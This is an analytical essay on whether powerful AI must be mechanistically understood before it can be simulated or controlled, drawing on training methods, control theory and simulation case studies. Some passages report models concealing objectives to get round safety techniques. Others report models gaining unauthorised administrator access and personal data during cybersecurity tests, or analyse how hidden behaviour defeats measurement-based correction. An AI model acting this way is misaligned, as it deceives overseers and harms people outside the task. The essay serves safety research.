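# Must a Powerful AI Be Understood Before It Can Be Simulated or Controlled?

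## The argument that a powerful AI must be understood first

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Some people in the field argue that nobody can safely build or oversee a powerful AI without first understanding how it works. The main reply is that engineers often predict and control things they only partly understand, sometimes by using simulation. For example, they build and run a model of a bridge or an aircraft to see how it behaves. If the reply holds for AI, developers could test a powerful system in simulation first and work out how it functions later, if at all.

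The dispute matters in practice because developers mostly don't understand the systems they make. This is a result of how they make them.

### How developers train a neural network

Today's strongest AI models are neural networks, which are long calculations containing adjustable numbers called weights. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude first turns text into numbers. A layer of the network multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to each sum, commonly replacing it with zero if it is negative. The results become the input to the next layer, which has its own weights. The last layer produces a probability for every word that might come next.

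The weights start out random, so the predictions start out worthless. Developers choose a measure of error, the loss, which in this case is high whenever the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next in a piece of writing. Let w stand for the full list of weights and L(w) for the loss. Calculus yields the gradient, ∇L(w), a list showing how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight went up slightly. One step of training then changes all the weights together:

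w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size, and the minus sign moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The computer repeats this step an enormous number of times with new text. Later stages of training replace next-word error with other scores, such as ratings of whole answers, and adjust the weights in much the same way.

Developers don't write instructions telling a model how to translate French or add numbers. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." The developers have every weight, and can print the list, copy it, and in principle redo the whole calculation by hand. But inside the model "it's just a bunch of numbers", as the Anthropic researcher Joshua Batson said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually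 thinks*. A trained network has no line of code that does a particular task, the way a payroll program has a line that applies the tax rate. Each neuron, the unit that computes one of the network's sums, connects to thousands of others, and according to OpenAI most neurons seem to do many different jobs.

A model's developers may not know how it does even simple addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Rather than a memorised table of sums or the method children learn at school, it found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit exactly, which combine to give 95. Nobody designed this procedure, and nobody at the company knew of it until they looked. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one. They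 suspect that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. Asking a model how it works is therefore no substitute for examining its computation, but even for a prompt of a few dozen words, that took a few hours of human effort and recovered only a fraction of the computation.

### Understanding, simulation and control

Mechanistic understanding means knowing which internal parts and processes produce a system's behaviour, well enough to explain why it behaves as it does. The two-path account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 is a small example. Behavioural evidence comes only from observing what a system does when it runs. That Claude answers 95, and gets a thousand other sums right, is behavioural evidence, and it may be very good evidence about how Claude will do on the next sum.

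Simulation means running a model of a system, or running the system itself in imitated surroundings, to learn what it would do. A model in this sense represents the system, as an engineer's model represents a bridge, whereas an "AI model" is itself the system people want to know about. Control means keeping a system's behaviour within limits set in advance, despite disturbances. A thermostat controls a room's temperature in this sense, but the definition doesn't specify how much information about the room must be built into the thermostat or known to its designer.

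"Understanding" can also shift in meaning between understanding the training method and understanding the network it produces. Developers understand the method quite well; its core is the one line of algebra above. But they don't understand the resulting network, which is what people will release for real use.

### The four premises

The argument below is reconstructed from claims that defenders of the view make in different places, and no single author has laid it out in this form. The claims are arranged so that a reader can test each one separately.

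1. Keeping a system safe requires predicting what it will do in the situations that matter.
2. Simulation cannot supply those predictions unless somebody already understands the system.
3. Trial and error cannot supply them, because some failures of a powerful AI are irreversible.
4. Developers build such systems by methods that leave them without an understanding of the result.

The conclusion is that nobody can safely build or oversee such systems until somebody understands them.

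The argument has four premises: people can keep a powerful AI safe only if they can predict its behavior where it matters; simulation can supply those predictions only if people understand the system; trial and error does not supply them; and people do not understand the system. These premises alone do not imply that people cannot keep the system safe. The argument also needs a premise that usually goes unstated, that predictions can come only from understanding, simulation or trial and error. Adding it makes the argument valid, but it is not obviously true. An insurer predicts how many of its customers will crash next year without understanding any of them. A defender could answer that the insurer's records are themselves trial and error on a large scale, in which earlier customers had the crashes.

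The argument has two other weaknesses. Premise 3 covers only some failures, so it rules out trial and error only for those. Developers can still use trial and error for behaviour that people can correct afterward, and the conclusion should be narrowed to reflect this. The argument also doesn't specify how much understanding is required. Premise 4 is plausible if it means that developers lack a full mechanistic understanding of their models. But if a rough, partial understanding is enough to make simulations trustworthy, premises 2 and 4 could both be true and the conclusion false, since developers might have that partial understanding and lack only the full kind. Much of the disagreement depends on this vague standard for understanding.

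Developers have conceded more on premise 4 than on the other three. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company made a related admission in its October 2026 prospectus for investors. It said that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Companies list risks in a prospectus so that shareholders cannot complain later, which is a reason to read that statement as a possibility rather than a forecast. The 2025 statement about understanding had no such legal purpose.

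Current practice fits premise 1 less well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, records that several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The developers could not predict what the models would do but tried to limit the harm anyway, though this does not show that they kept anyone safe. In passages that appear in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the report says it is unclear whether present safeguards will work on more capable systems, and describes model behaviour as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Still, a sufficiently good safeguard would keep a system safe without anyone knowing what the system was going to do, and premise 1 as worded does not allow for this.

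### Soares's statement and Grace's

The clearest early source is a July 2015 essay by Nate Soares on the research method of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the alignment of AI more capable than people. The essay states the first claim in a heading: "Creating a powerful AI system without understanding why it works is dangerous" (MIRI, 2015). Soares granted that trial and error with neural networks had already led to many useful applications, and that other researchers were working on tools for seeing inside those networks. But he was worried about superintelligent agents. He wanted an unusually high level of confidence in them before any live testing began, and wrote that "trial and error alone won't cut it". He called extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient".

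Soares's example was an experiment that Bird and Layzell ran in 2002. They used a genetic algorithm, which varies candidate designs at random and keeps the ones that score best, to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a regular rate. Human designers build oscillators with capacitors, but one evolved solution ignored them. It used the circuit tracks on the board as a radio aerial and amplified an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. This circuit would have been no use to them if they had wanted one that worked on other boards in other rooms. Soares pointed out that if they had tested on a virtual circuit board, they would have built into it the features they thought relevant. They would not have included the tracks' ability to pick up radio signals, so the tests would not have revealed the problem.

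This is good support for premise 2, but not quite straightforward. Bird and Layzell understood their search program well, since a genetic algorithm is simple, but they had not thought of a property of the board. A better understanding of how the program varied and selected designs would not, by itself, have made them think of radio. Soares asked for more than that. He wanted an understanding of why the search should be expected to produce *only* satisfactory solutions, which is a demanding standard that covers both the search and its surroundings.

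Soares most wanted a different kind of understanding from the mechanistic understanding in the four premises. He compared the state of AI with the state of chess before 1950, when Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess if it had unlimited time to search every line of play. No machine could run such a program, but people now knew what a practical chess program was an approximation of, and forty-six years later Deep Blue beat the world champion. Soares argued that nobody had reached even Shannon's stage for a powerful AI. A programmer given a computer the size of Jupiter and asked for an AI that makes as much diamond as possible would not know what to write. The known brute-force methods try out enormous numbers of programs as guesses about the world and check only whether each one predicts the AI's observations, without examining how the programs work. The diamond-making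 AI would need to look inside its model of the world and find the carbon atoms there. A theory of how to do this comes before the system exists, while mechanistic understanding comes after a network is trained, and a developer might have either one without the other.

Katja Grace's version, written for the research group AI Impacts, is more modest. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, start from history: people have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms. Developers of AI in 2024 instead took random systems and modified them repeatedly in the direction of the behaviour they wanted, which left the mechanisms unknown. Systems with unknown mechanisms are more likely to have undesired consequences than well-understood ones. If the systems are powerful, those consequences may be catastrophic. ("X-risk" is short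 for existential risk, a threat to humanity as a whole.)

This argument is about odds. It doesn't involve simulation or the claim that safety is impossible without understanding, so a reader could accept every step and still decide that the extra risk was worth taking. Grace and colleagues list two counterarguments themselves. The first disputes the history, because drug development seems to get by on trial and error with little mechanistic understanding. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from AI Impacts, instead uses the example of biological products, which people have used and improved without deep knowledge of them. The second counterargument is that a higher chance of undesired consequences implies nothing about their size. This seems more damaging to the argument as Grace and colleagues wrote it, because only the word "powerful" supports the step from "undesired" to "catastrophic".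 Premise 3 of the reconstruction at least gives a reason, irreversibility, why the size of a failure should change what counts as an acceptable way of learning about it. The AI Impacts list also names people who have discussed eight of its ten arguments favourably. It names no one for the argument about powerful black boxes, which is odd because Soares's heading is nearly the same claim.

### Cannell's comparison with computer graphics

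Three days after the essay appeared on the institute's site, Soares posted it to the discussion forum LessWrong (So8res, 2015, *MIRI's Approach*). Jacob Cannell, who disagreed with most of the essay, wrote the top-voted comment.

Cannell objected in part to the picture of builders who have no idea what they are building. He wrote that anyone can download an optimiser and train a network they don't understand, but that such people are not the ones to worry about. A good researcher, he argued, has to know what is going on inside the network at a suitable level of abstraction. He compared the training process to an army of engineers, each working on a tiny portion of a circuit. Whoever manages the army needs a good high-level grasp of the project but can leave the details to the engineers. In the terms used above, Cannell was saying that partial understanding exists and is the kind that matters.

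The other part concerned what sort of field machine learning is. Cannell described older computer science as a search for exact solutions and proofs about them. Machine learning, he wrote, is "much more like computer graphics or simulation, where everything is always an approximation". A graphics program cannot follow all the light moving through a scene. Programmers therefore divide space into nested boxes and treat distant or uninteresting regions coarsely, or they trace a sample of light paths from both the lamp and the camera. They then add many special tricks for particular materials and situations. They judge a new technique by running it and comparing it with the old one, without trying to prove that it is better. Cannell thought safety would have to advance in the same way, through tests on early and limited systems.

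Soares replied that he was not looking for exact solutions either, and would accept an answer made up largely of statistical modelling. He argued that a field can lack exact solutions without being reduced to a collection of special cases. The builders of "expert systems" in the 1970s, programs that reasoned from databases of hand-written facts using ad hoc rules, could have used Cannell's defence that the world is uncertain, exact answers are unavailable, and the interesting solutions are therefore too complicated to analyse. They would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others worked out probabilistic graphical models, a general method for representing which uncertain facts bear on which others, and this made a whole class of ad hoc solutions obsolete. Soares expected more discoveries of comparable importance. Cannell answered that graphical models had displaced expert systems quickly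 in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. In robotics, computer vision and speech recognition, he said, the ad hoc systems had carried on for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

Soares then proposed a test of intuitions, in which one meets a programmer from the future who knows how to build a general AI and asks how it forms its picture of the world. He strongly expected a clear explanation of the set-up and why it works, and wondered if Cannell expected the reply to be "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell thought the programmer would use neural networks but would have pretty detailed knowledge of what their circuits were doing. Eleven years later, the "big neural net" reply, which neither of them predicted, is the closest to the truth. This counts against Soares on the need for the missing theory, since very capable systems were built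 without it. It also counts against Cannell, because the high-level grasp he credited to good researchers has not extended to how their models do most of what they do. Overall, the exchange strengthens Premise 4.

The comparison with graphics has a weakness that Soares did not pursue. A programmer who renders a shadow wrongly can usually see the mistake within minutes and fix it. The physics of light is also known, so a slow, careful calculation will show what the fast one should have produced. Approximation by trial works well under those conditions. With a powerful AI, the correct result is harder to specify, and by premise 3 there may be no chance to try again after an error. Cannell gives good reason to think that proof is more than safety requires, but the fields he takes as models are ones where mistakes do little harm and are easy to fix.

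### Simulating an AI and simulating its surroundings

Cannell was comparing AI with the craft of simulation, which is a separate matter from simulating an AI. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single universal machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given a description of that machine and enough time and memory. Because an AI is a computation, this result seems to favour the critics of the argument. It may appear to imply that a computer can simulate any AI, and that people can therefore predict any AI without understanding it. How far these conclusions hold depends on what one proposes to simulate.

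A universal machine could run an AI that nobody has built yet if somebody supplied its description, but that description does not exist until training has produced the weights. Turing's result guarantees that some program would reproduce the future system, but does not identify which one. Developers who want to know in advance what next year's model will do have to rely on theory or on trends in earlier models.

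By contrast, the developers of an AI that already exists have its weights and code, and can run an exact copy on as many inputs as they like. Many models choose their words partly at random, but a developer who records the random numbers can repeat a run exactly. Developers can do all this without understanding how the model works. Premise 2 as stated is therefore false for the AI itself, although a run reveals only what the model does with the inputs it was given.

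The remaining difficulty is simulating the model's surroundings. Suppose that h is everything the model has read or observed so far, and that its next action is a = f(w, h), where w is the model's weights. The developer knows f and w completely, and can compute a for any h. But after deployment, each h comes from the world. When the model acts, a customer, a website or a piece of machinery responds, and the next action depends on that response. To compute the second action, the developer needs the world's response to the first, which a tester can only imitate. Once an imitated response differs from the real one, the exact copy of the model is computing actions for a history that the deployed model doesn't have.

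Bird and Layzell's case has this structure. Anyone could have run their search program exactly, on any computer, but Soares's virtual board would have imitated the room incorrectly.

A simulated environment can also give a model access to real systems. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that, according to the company's prospectus, four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one incident, a model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, gathered further credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. The company found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Even so, the test had real consequences for somebody outside it, so anyone who hopes to replace risky trial and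 error with simulation has to be sure that the model cannot reach real systems from inside the simulation.

A narrower version of premise 2 can still hold. Running an existing AI in a simulated environment gives predictions about as good as the simulation. Building a good simulation takes knowledge of the world, and engineers and others have a fair amount of that. It also seems to take some knowledge of the AI. No simulation includes everything, so a tester must decide what to leave out, and what is safe to leave out depends on what the AI can exploit. For example, a circuit board's ability to pick up radio signals was irrelevant until a search process found a use for it.

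## How much a controller must know about what it controls

Premise 1 of the argument holds that people can keep a system safe only if they can predict what it will do in the situations that matter. An ordinary thermostat is a difficult case for this premise. It turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, and it works even if nobody has predicted the weather, the open windows or the number of guests. Control theorists have tried to establish how much information a controller must contain to do its job. The proof of one of their theorems gives premise 1 much less support than the theorem's title suggests.

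### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, called a controller a "regulator". They wanted to show that making a model is a necessary part of regulation, where earlier writers had treated it as optional. Let s be an event in the system, such as an aircraft arriving at an airport low on fuel, and let r be the regulator's response. Together s and r fix an outcome, z. The events occur with fixed probabilities, and the regulator may respond partly at random. Conant and Ashby measured its success by the entropy of the outcomes:

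H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. H(Z) depends only on how constant the outcome is, so a thermostat that reliably held a living room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit would count as a good regulator.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each event, so that r = h(s) for some function h. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes answers the same event with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. If one outcome is more likely overall, shifting a little probability to the response that produces it makes the probabilities more unequal, which lowers the entropy. If the outcomes are equally likely, a shift in either direction does the same. Since the entropy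 could be lowered, the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore choose randomly only between responses that lead to the same outcome, and a designer can remove this randomness by picking one response for each event.

Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because the function h maps the system's events to the regulator's actions. But a function can discard almost everything about its input. If some response produces the same outcome whatever the system does, a regulator that always makes that response is optimal, h is a constant, and the "model" contains no information about the system. The word "every" in the title is also too strong, because Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, though they called them unnecessarily complex. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *A straightforward explanation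 of the good regulator theorem*, a reader quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who thought the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper.

Commenters there also disagreed about whether the theorem covers thermostats. Richard Kennaway argued that it doesn't, because a thermostat measures only the room's temperature and gets no information about what is disturbing it. The thermostat would work as well with a heater twice as powerful. Conant and Ashby thought the theorem did extend to controllers that respond to errors, in a weaker sense of "model", but they considered responding to errors a primitive way to regulate. A cow's brain makes the body generate more heat once the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin detect cold air sooner, so the cow can start to warm itself before its blood cools. A room with a thermostat likewise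 has to get slightly too cold before the heating comes on. That hardly matters in a room, but a controller that waits for an error is no help against a failure that must not happen even once.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) repaired the theorem by changing what "model" means. In their version, the regulator has a state x, its environment has a state y, and the two change together step by step. An observer decides which combinations of x and y are acceptable, such as those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The regulator is good if there is some set of acceptable combinations that the pair never leaves once it is inside. For any regulator state x, the observer can list the environment states that appear with it in that set, and treat the list as what the regulator "believes" about its environment when it is in state x. Because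 the pair never leaves the set, if the list contains the true state of the environment before a step, the next list contains the true state after it. The lists therefore change like the beliefs of a reasoner who may forget information but doesn't rule out a possibility without reason.

Every good regulator can be read as having a model, without the exceptions that Conant and Ashby had to allow, but the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore a single, unchanging list. At the other extreme is a detective whose beliefs about a case change with every clue. Conant and Ashby had concluded that a designer should always start by building a model, and Virgo and colleagues reject this because of cases like the doorstop. By their theorem, a regulator has a model of this kind if and only if it regulates successfully, so knowing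 that a regulator must "have a model" does not help a designer decide what to put in it.

Even a much stronger theorem would have been about what the controller contains, whereas premise 1 is about what people know. Conant and Ashby allowed that a model might have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", and they applied their result to the brain, which nobody designed. An engineer could train a neural network to run a chemical plant and get a controller containing an excellent model of the plant that the engineer can't read.

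### The internal model principle and requisite variety

The internal model principle in control theory is a similar but more rigorous result. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) considers a controller that must follow an outside signal, such as a moving target, and that receives input only when there is an error. When the controller follows the signal perfectly, the error is zero and it receives no input, yet it must keep changing its action as the signal changes. It can do so only if its internal state moves in step with whatever generates the signal. Wonham proves that under these conditions the controller contains a faithful copy of the signal generator's dynamics.

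A familiar example is the integrator, a part of many industrial controllers that keeps a running total of past errors. When the errors stop, the total stays constant. This is enough to hold a setting against a constant disturbance, because the unchanging total is an adequate model of that disturbance.

The internal model principle is usually summarised as saying that a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment. *The internal model principle*, an explanatory post on the Alignment Forum, calls this a sentence "where every word needs a footnote". The required model is of the outside signal, which may be far simpler than the machine under control. The principle also applies to perfect tracking, whereas safety usually needs only that behaviour stays within limits. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) points out that the classical proof is for linear systems,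 in which doubling an input doubles its effect, and that nonlinear systems have no equally complete version without further assumptions. The paper offers a looser result for any controller and world that a computer program could represent. The more the controller simplifies the world's output, the more likely it is that the controller and the world share information, though the controller still need not contain a working copy of the world.

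The law of requisite variety concerns how many different things a controller can do. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, presented it as a game played on a table. A disturbance picks a row, the regulator sees which row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. Assume that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that meeting two disturbances with the same response always gives two different results. Then with nine rows and three columns, even the best play leaves at least three different outcomes. Measured in logarithms, the variety of the outcomes can't be less than the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses:

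V_outcome ≥ V_disturbance − V_response

A press photographer who has to cope with twenty combinations of light and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings. This is an example of Ashby's law of requisite variety. Ashby thought the law mattered most when a small regulator faces a very large system, because rearranging the regulator's internal parts cannot get it past the limit the law sets.

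A controller doesn't always need as much variety as its environment, though people often shorten the law to that claim. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that passive buffering also absorbs disturbances. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. Ashby compared a tortoise with a fencer. The tortoise's shell reduces a great variety of bites and blows to almost nothing without any information about the attacker, while the fencer wears no armour and has to watch every move.

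In Ashby's account, gaining knowledge means discovering a constraint on the disturbances a regulator faces. A regulator may seem inadequate because its designer has counted every disturbance that seems possible. If the designer finds that some of them never occur, or occur only together, the true variety is smaller and regulation may be possible. The designer can use this constraint without knowing why it holds.

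### Controlling a system with an unknown gain

Suppose an engineer has to keep an output y at zero, where

y = g·u + d

Here u is the controller's setting, g (the gain) is how strongly the output responds to it, and d is a disturbance. In a heated room, y would be the difference from the desired temperature, u the heater setting and d the effect of the weather. The engineer knows neither g nor d. The controller measures y and follows one rule, in which k is a number the engineer chooses:

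u_next = u − k·y

If d stays constant, the next output is

y_next = g(u − k·y) + d = (1 − gk)·y

The disturbance cancels out, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − gk, so the error dies away whenever gk is between 0 and 2. If the engineer knows only that the gain g is between 0.5 and 3, choosing k = 0.5 puts gk between 0.25 and 1.5, and the error dies away for every gain in that range.

| True gain g | Each step multiplies the error by | Error over four steps |
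|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 8, 6, 4.5, 3.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 8, 12, 18, 27 |

Control fails in the last two rows. When g exceeds 4, each overcorrection is larger than the last, and when g has the wrong sign, every correction pushes the output further from its target.

The rule is an integrator, since u is a running total of past errors multiplied by −k. By the time the error is gone, u has settled at −d/g. This value depends on the true disturbance d and the true gain g, but the engineer still doesn't know either of them.

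The engineer expects a gain of at most 3, and control starts to fail at 4, so there is a safety margin between the two. A smaller k widens it. With k = 0.1 the rule tolerates any gain up to 20, but if the gain is 0.5, the error takes about fourteen steps to halve, compared with two to three steps at k = 0.5. The engineer can know less about g if slower correction is acceptable.

The disturbance d need not be constant either. If it changes by at most r at each step, then with k = 0.5 and any gain in the expected range, each step shrinks the existing error to at most three quarters of its size and adds at most r. The error is therefore at most 4r plus an amount that shrinks toward zero over time. The error itself may never reach zero, as the internal model principle suggests, because an integrator models a constant and d now varies. But if an engineer can bound r and tolerate an error of 4r,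 the controller is still guaranteed to bring the error close to that limit or below it eventually.

All of this works only if the equation has the right form. Suppose the sensor reports each value of y one step late. The output then follows y_next = y − gk·y_previous, and the error shrinks to zero only if gk is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5 and a true gain of 3, gk is 1.5, and the output swings more and more widely. Control fails even though the engineer's bounds on g were correct, because the equation left out the delay.

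The engineer in this example can't predict the path of y or the final value of u, only that y will shrink towards zero for every gain between 0.5 and 3. If premise 1 requires a forecast of what the system will do, it is false. But people do need to know enough about the system to guarantee that it will stay within limits with the controller attached, which is a weaker form of the premise. For that guarantee, they need bounds on a few quantities and reason to believe the equation. In practice, much of the difficulty is in justifying the equation.

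### Virtual patients for insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin and must take it. An automatic system can deliver it using a glucose sensor, a pump and a control algorithm. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low, so a bad algorithm could kill someone. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of these algorithms. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a review, describes the simulator's 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Equations model how glucose moves through the stomach, the gut and the rest of the body, and the simulator also reproduces sensor and pump errors.

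Each virtual patient is a list of numbers. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* explains that the developers drew these lists from a joint distribution meant to cover the variation found in real patients. This corresponds to knowing that g is between 0.5 and 3. Nobody has to know the insulin sensitivity of the next person to wear the pump, provided the algorithm works across the whole range and that person falls inside it. Developers can quickly test the algorithm across the range, since simulating a day of automatic control takes less than two seconds. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes how researchers at Cambridge used their own simulator to test rare but potentially harmful situations, such as sensor failures, large calibration errors and unannounced meals.

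But the equations had gaps. The 2008 version underestimated how often glucose would fall too low, the most dangerous error it could make. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat and colleagues, 2019), its developers added a nonlinear effect of insulin at low glucose levels in 2013, along with glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Both versions gave the same glucose curve for the same meal at breakfast and at dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that a 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. Exercise was missing too, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. Adding more virtual patients would not have fixed these faults, because the same incomplete equations were used for every patient.

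The simulator was still useful because the regulator limited its role to replacing animal tests, and trials in people still followed. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, warns that good performance in simulation "does not guarantee" good performance in a patient, and recommends simulation for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs. The case is evidence that partial knowledge can support a useful test of a controller. But the simulator's developers had physiology to guide the equations and measurements of real patients to set the ranges, so they understood a good deal compared with what is known about AI systems.

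### Hanford's spare fuel channels

The B reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, was the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium. Some hours after it first started up in September 1944, its power began to fall, and eventually the reactor shut down. It later recovered, but the same thing happened when the operators restarted it. The cause was xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that it can stop the chain reaction. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 over several hours. When the reactor is off, the xenon decays and the reactor can run again.

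Nobody had known xenon-135 would do this. The physicist John Wheeler had considered that a fission product might absorb neutrons, but he did not know which one or how strongly. The reactor recovered permanently because engineers at DuPont, which built it, had provided 2,004 fuel channels instead of the 1,500 in the physicists' design. Loading the extra channels with uranium produced enough additional neutrons to make up for those the xenon absorbed.

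In the heated-room example, the rule can cope with a disturbance d of any size only because the setting u has no limit. A real heater has a maximum, and no rule can compensate once d is large enough. Adding the spare channels was like raising that maximum before anyone knew how large the disturbance would be.

Hanford is probably the best evidence that safety margins can substitute for knowledge, but its margin worked only because several facts were favourable. Xenon absorbed neutrons, and the margin was extra fuel, which supplies them. If the surprise had been a surplus of neutrons, extra fuel would have made it worse, and the operators would have needed more absorbing material. The xenon effect also levels off, because xenon disappears faster as more of it builds up, so a finite margin could cover it. The failure was slow and ended in a shutdown, which gave the physicists time to identify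 the xenon before deciding what to do. Nuclear weapons laboratories also compare margins with uncertainties for warheads they no longer test by detonation, but they can draw on decades of earlier tests.

### What bounds could developers state for an AI?

Suppose y is how far a model's rate of some harmful behaviour exceeds the rate its developers will accept, and u is the strength of the training they apply to reduce it. To rely on the simple rule, they would need to know that more training reduces the behaviour, roughly how strongly, and how long the effect takes to appear. They can estimate all this by experiment, without knowing how the model works.

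The sensor is a more serious difficulty. If the model conceals an amount c of the harmful behaviour, the developers measure y − c, and the rule drives the *measured* value to zero while leaving the true value at c. A bound on c would be enough to bound the harm. But training against visible misbehaviour might teach a model to hide more of it, in which case c grows with the correction and a bound from earlier tests no longer applies. Anthropic has warned investors about concealment, so the worry is not only theoretical. Unlike a heater, whose response to its setting doesn't depend on how the thermostat works, an AI may well respond to correction differently depending on how people are checking it.

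Developers can state firmer bounds on what a model can reach, such as how much money it can spend, how many actions it can take in an hour, and which computers it can connect to. No general procedure can determine from a program's code whether it will ever attempt a particular action, but a spending limit can hold even if the model tries to exceed it. The payment system must be able to enforce that limit against an AI that may be good at finding weaknesses in such systems. Models have already got into outside computers during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. These limits also prevent only harm that would require exceeding them, and a model that gives people advice can do harm through what they do with it.

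One could instead try to bound the outcomes that people care about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, a society could keep control of its food supply without directly controlling every AI that affects it. The paper applies Ashby's law, under which whoever is in control must have enough capacity to deal with the disturbances. This is demanding because the disturbances include whatever a capable AI might do to farms, markets and transport. Grain stocks would provide a margin against some of them, but deciding how large the stocks should be requires a bound on the disruption. Developers and governments have less evidence for setting that bound than the builders of the diabetes simulator had. The builders could measure patients from the population that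 would later wear the pumps, but developers and governments can measure only earlier AI models, and the next one may be able to do things that none of them could.

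## Predicting a whole from partial knowledge of its parts

Premise 2 of the argument holds that a simulation cannot give useful predictions unless somebody already understands the system. Its strongest opponent is Herbert Simon, who worked on organisations, economics and human thinking and wrote long before the dispute about AI began. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, whose first chapter began as a lecture in 1968, Simon (1996) asked how a simulation can tell people something they do not already know. He granted that a simulation is no better than the assumptions built into it and that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, but he gave two reasons why he thought people could still learn from simulations.

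### Simon's two answers

People can know the right premises without knowing what follows from them. Meteorologists know the equations for how air behaves at each point, but nobody can work out by hand what the whole atmosphere will do, so they use a computer. Similarly, engineers often know the mechanical, electrical or chemical laws for every component but find it hard to predict how the assembled components will behave.

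A defender of premise 2 can accept this, since somebody in these cases does understand the parts. But it narrows the premise a good deal, because the simulation requires only knowledge of the parts and how they connect, not prior understanding of the whole.

Simon's bolder claim was that simulation can help even when people know little about the laws that govern the parts. People seldom want to predict everything about a system, and to predict a few properties they need to know only the internal structure that affects them. An engineer may need to know a material's strength in tension and compression, but not whether it is wood or iron. Chemists knew a great deal about molecules before they had a theory of atoms. Simon called this lucky, because otherwise the safety of bridges might depend on whether physicists had the right theory of elementary particles.

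His best example is a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann studied, which is how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. The answer depends on how often each part fails and how the parts connect. The parts could be relays, whose physics engineers know very well, or neurons, whose workings they know badly. In a simple version, three parts do the same calculation and the machine takes the majority answer. If each part is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

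3p²(1 − p) + p³

When p is 1%, this comes to about 0.03%. The calculation requires no knowledge of how a relay or a neuron works, but it does assume that the parts fail independently. If all three parts share a power supply and a fault in it corrupts them together, the majority vote doesn't help. Noticing that they share a power supply requires a little knowledge of the physical parts.

Simon thought this kind of prediction worked especially well for systems that evolution or a designer has adapted to some purpose. Someone who knows that Arctic animals hunt each other by sight on snow can predict that they have white fur without knowing their biology. An economist who knows only that a firm maximises profit can often predict how it will change its prices after a new sales tax. Both predictions rely on knowing the system's goal and surroundings, and require very little knowledge of what is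 inside it.

### Why a rough description of the parts can be enough

Simon's explanation for the luck was that many systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the parts within each subsystem affect one another strongly, while the subsystems affect one another only weakly. For example, suppose a perfectly insulated building has two rooms, A and B, each divided by a thin partition into two cubicles. The cubicles in room A start at 26 and 22 °C, and those in room B at 18 and 14 °C. The temperature difference between the two cubicles in each room halves every hour, while the difference between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks by only 2% an hour because the wall between them is thick.

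| Time | Difference within each room | Difference between the rooms' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 °C | 8 °C |
| 5 hours | 0.1 °C | 7.2 °C |
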